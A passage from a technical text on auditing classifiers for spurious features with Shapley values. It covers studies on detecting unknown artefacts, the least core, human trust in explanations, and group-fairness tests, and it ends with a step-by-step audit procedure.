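All of this assumes that the auditor has a suspect in mind. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder situation in which the user of an explanation does not know what the spurious signal is. They planted chosen artefacts in partly synthetic datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation:

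- feature attribution, the family to which Shapley values belong
- concept activation, which measures a model's response to concepts that people define
- training point ranking, which orders the training examples by their importance for a prediction

The explanations were ineffective when the user did not already know about the artefact, especially when it was something like a blurred background rather than a distinct object. Feature attribution also indicated that some models depended on an artefact when they did not.

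Shapley values seem, from their definition, to have the same weakness with a blurred background. If the players are pixels, no single player corresponds to the blur, and the credit for it spreads over the whole background. An auditor can make the blur a player, so that leaving it out replaces the blurred background with a sharp one, but only if they already suspect the blur.

False alarms can arise even in the marginal game. An image classifier's output typically depends on every pixel, so an artefact can get a nonzero score even if no training image contained it. The auditor therefore needs to know what score is normal for a model that does not rely on the artefact.

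*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful and concludes that some post hoc explanations may be effective for unknown signals. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of models that rely on a spurious signal with explanations of models that do not. An auditor of a deployed model usually has no second model to compare it with and would have to train one.

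### A planted marker and the least core

Nagarajan and colleagues added a red marker to all dog pictures, 30% of cat pictures and no bird pictures, then trained two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, to distinguish the three animals. The marker was therefore a misleading cue for "dog" in a picture of a cat. They divided each picture into 64 patches, replaced left-out patches with a fixed baseline, and used Shapley values to explain the network's raw score for "cat".

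The marker's effect depended on how much of the cat was visible. It raised the cat score when the rest of the picture gave little evidence of a cat, presumably because birds never had a marker, and lowered the score when the evidence was strong. A Shapley value averages over both situations, so it can be positive even if the marker lowers the cat score in the complete picture.

Nagarajan and colleagues compare it with the least core, another way to divide the worth of a game. It looks for shares x that add up to v(N) and leave no coalition with much less than it could earn alone:

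$$\min_{x,\;\varepsilon\ge 0}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N),\qquad \sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } S$$

For example, suppose a picture consists of a marker and two patches of cat. Each of the three is worth 1 alone, and a cat patch with the marker is worth 2. The two cat patches together are worth 4, but the complete picture is worth only 3. The marker adds 1 to the empty coalition, 1 to a single cat patch and −1 to the two cat patches together, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

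In the least core, the two cat patches must get at least 4 − ε. Since the total is 3, at most ε − 1 is left for the marker, which must get at least 1 − ε. The smallest ε that allows both is 1, and the marker's share is then 0. The remaining 3 can be split between the cat patches in any way that gives each at least 1, so the least core can contain many divisions and the auditor needs a rule for choosing one.

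In the experiment, the least core also gave the marker less credit:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect of the marker with weak evidence of a cat | 0.351 | 0.917 |
| Mean effect of the marker with strong evidence of a cat | −0.373 | −1.331 |
| Mean Shapley value of a marker patch | 0.220 | 0.419 |
| Mean least-core share of a marker patch | 0.041 | −0.221 |

None of these scores are exact, because Nagarajan and colleagues estimated the Shapley values from 100 random orders per picture and the least core from 6,400 sampled coalitions. They also kept only correctly classified pictures in which the marker's effect changed sign in this way, so the figures do not describe cat pictures in general.

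A smaller score is not necessarily better for an auditor looking for spurious features. Both networks respond to the marker, but the ResNet-50 share of 0.041 could make it look harmless. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest using the gap between the Shapley value and the least-core share as a warning sign. In a further test on natural photographs, they used regions that people had judged not to be part of the main object, such as the flames in a picture of a stove. The Shapley value exceeded the least-core share for 82.5% of these regions in ResNet-50 and 80.6% in ViT-B/16, compared with 33.1% and 40.5% of randomly placed control regions.

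But they selected regions that showed a change of sign and excluded controls that showed one. The result therefore shows that the gap accompanies such a change, but not how well the gap would identify spurious regions in unselected pictures. An auditor can also test a suspect region more directly by removing it from the complete picture, which takes one extra run of the network and no linear programme.

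### What people did with the scores

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested how Shapley values affect human decisions. They recruited 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 decisions about whether a case was risky. Participants saw the model's risk score and the case data. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, with short written explanations. The variants used the same chart layout but different games. The table shows odds ratios relative to the control condition for five of the eight variants.

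| Game | Odds of a correct decision | Odds of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Average baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy, but some raised confidence considerably. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations consistently increased confidence, and they warn of automation bias, excessive trust in a machine's output. "Consistently" is too strong for the marginal game, whose ratio of 1.11 has a standard error of 0.14, so it is compatible with no effect. Errors in the model's score affected accuracy far more, with an odds ratio of 0.19.

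The study does not measure how often an auditor would notice a spurious feature, because its participants were asked to judge risk and their charts showed only approximate Shapley values. It does give reason to distrust an auditor's feeling of having understood a model, because the conditional game raised confidence the most, and that game can give large scores to features the model does not use. A chart of four features would also hide a spurious signal spread over many columns or many absent features.

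### Absent substructures and random negatives

A classifier can rely on a feature's absence as well as its presence, and the absence can be spurious too. In the A3 experiment of Mastropietro and colleagues, the forest classified random compounds as inactive almost entirely because of features they lacked. These compounds served as negatives, and most presumably lack the substructures typical of compounds that bind to the receptor.

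Whether this reliance is sound depends on the intended use. The experiment did not test different uses, so any answer is an interpretation. If chemists are searching a large and varied collection, most candidates will resemble the random compounds, and lacking every known binding substructure is good evidence of inactivity. If they are choosing among close variants of a known ligand, even the candidates that don't bind will have those substructures. The forest would then have learned to separate ligands from unrelated compounds, which is easier than the task the chemists need. It could also reject a compound that binds through a new structure, because that compound lacks the familiar ones.

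Suppose a classifier calls a compound active if it has a particular core structure, which 95% of the ligands and 2% of random compounds have. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 96.5%. If we replace the random compounds with inactive variants that all have the core structure, the same classifier's accuracy falls to 47.5%. The forest of Feldmann and colleagues failed in this way on single-target compounds that contain caffeine, if the records are right.

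The choice of background data affects whether an auditor notices that the classifier relies on a feature's absence. The marginal score for lacking the core structure is −0.485 when the background is half ligands and half random compounds, but only −0.02 when it is all random compounds. A small score for an absence may therefore mean only that the feature is rare in the background.

### Group differences in the scores

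Some suspect attributes are not inputs to the model, such as a person's race or the laboratory that measured a sample. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, propose a test for protected groups that an auditor could also use for a laboratory. They say that a model f gives equal treatment if the whole list of Shapley values, S(f, X), is statistically independent of group membership Z:

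$$S(f,X)\perp Z$$

To test whether the scores depend on a person's group, an auditor computes the Shapley values for a set of people and trains a second classifier, the inspector, to predict each person's group from those values alone. The auditor then measures the inspector's AUC on people it was not trained on. If the scores are independent of the group, the AUC will differ from 0.5 only by chance, and a statistical test shows whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

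The protected attribute's own score is not enough to detect every difference in outputs between groups. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which x₁ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, the group is defined by x₁², and the output is proportional to x₁. The group's score is 0 in both the marginal and the conditional game, even though the outputs are twice as far from 0 in one group as in the other.

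Equal treatment is stricter than demographic parity, which requires only that the outputs have the same distribution in every group. The scores and a constant add up to the output, so if the scores are independent of the group, the output is too. The reverse does not hold. For example, if a model outputs x₁ + x₂ and the distributions of x₁ and x₂ are swapped between two groups, the outputs can have the same distribution in both groups although the distributions of the scores differ.

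Mougan and colleagues tried the test on an XGBoost model with 10,000 simulated people, varying how strongly one feature correlated with the group. When the label depended on this feature, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation. When the label did not depend on it, the AUC stayed near 0.5, whereas an inspector given the inputs themselves gave a false positive. In US census data on income, comparisons between racial groups gave higher AUCs for the scores than for the outputs, and education contributed strongly to the difference.

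If an inspector has better than random accuracy, group membership can be predicted from the scores, and the test can point to the features responsible. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, goes too far in writing that such an inspector "proves that the model is treating groups differently". A linear model applies the same weights to everyone, but in the marginal game it fails the test whenever a feature it uses has a different distribution in the two groups. The feature may be a proxy for the group or a legitimate requirement that one group meets more often, so a person has to decide whether it is spurious or unfair.

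Passing the test is not conclusive either. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression as the inspector, which would miss the difference in the x₁² example. It can rank people only by increasing or decreasing x₁, and both rankings give an AUC of 0.5.

### An audit in order

The auditor should name the suspect features before computing any scores, because explanations are least reliable when nobody knows what to look for. The list should include the absence of particular features, groups of columns that carry the same information, and attributes that are not inputs, such as the source of each record. For each suspect, it should state where the association with the label might not hold. To find out how much the audit can detect, the auditor can plant an artefact in a copy of the training data, train one model on the copy and another on the original, and ask a colleague who does not know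 about the artefact to examine both models.

The auditor next chooses the game, the background data, the output scale and the size of score that will count as reliance. Fixing these in advance prevents the auditor from choosing, perhaps unintentionally, a setting that gives the expected answer. The marginal game is better for finding out which features the classifier uses. The conditional game can serve as a second analysis to look for proxies, as long as the auditor does not report its scores as proof that the classifier uses a feature. The background data should contain inputs with and without each suspect feature.

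The auditor then computes the scores and adds them up separately for present and absent features in each class, with separate totals for positive and negative scores. The totals should include misclassified instances, where a spurious feature often conflicts with a genuine one. Each group of related columns also needs its own total.

A large score is a reason for further tests, and the two 90% accurate classifiers from the start of this section show what each test can add:

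| Test | Classifier reads the genuine feature | Classifier reads the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test data | 90% | 90% |
| Outputs that change when the spurious feature changes | None | All |
| Accuracy after retraining without the spurious feature | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label | 90% | 50% |

An auditor can confirm that the classifier uses a suspect feature by changing that feature, keeping the rest of the instance the same, and checking whether the output changes. Where possible, the auditor should change the object itself, for example by photographing the same animal without snow, because flipping a single column can create an impossible input. Related columns have to change together, because any left unchanged may keep the output the same.

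Retraining without the feature shows whether the task needs it. In the table, accuracy stays at 90% in both cases because the new model can use the genuine feature. This does not show which feature the original classifier used, but it does show that the spurious one can be dropped without losing accuracy. If accuracy falls, the feature may still be spurious, since a spurious feature also helps on ordinary test data. The auditor should score the retrained model as well, because it may have switched to another column with the same spurious signal.

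An auditor can show that the feature is spurious, and that relying on it does harm, only by using data in which the association between the feature and the label is broken. For the A3 forest, these data could be inactive compounds that contain the ligands' typical substructures and active compounds that lack them. For pictures of wolves and huskies, they are wolves on grass and huskies in snow. The auditor should report accuracy separately for each combination of label and suspect feature, because an overall average can hide a failure in a rare combination.

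Such data may not exist until the classifier is in use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes comparing the scores on new data with those on the training data, which requires no new labels. A second classifier is trained to tell the two sets of scores apart, much as the inspector does for groups. This can give early warning that a suspect feature has become more or less common among the inputs. But if the inputs stay the same and only their relation to the label changes, the scores stay the same too, so the auditor still needs some new labels.
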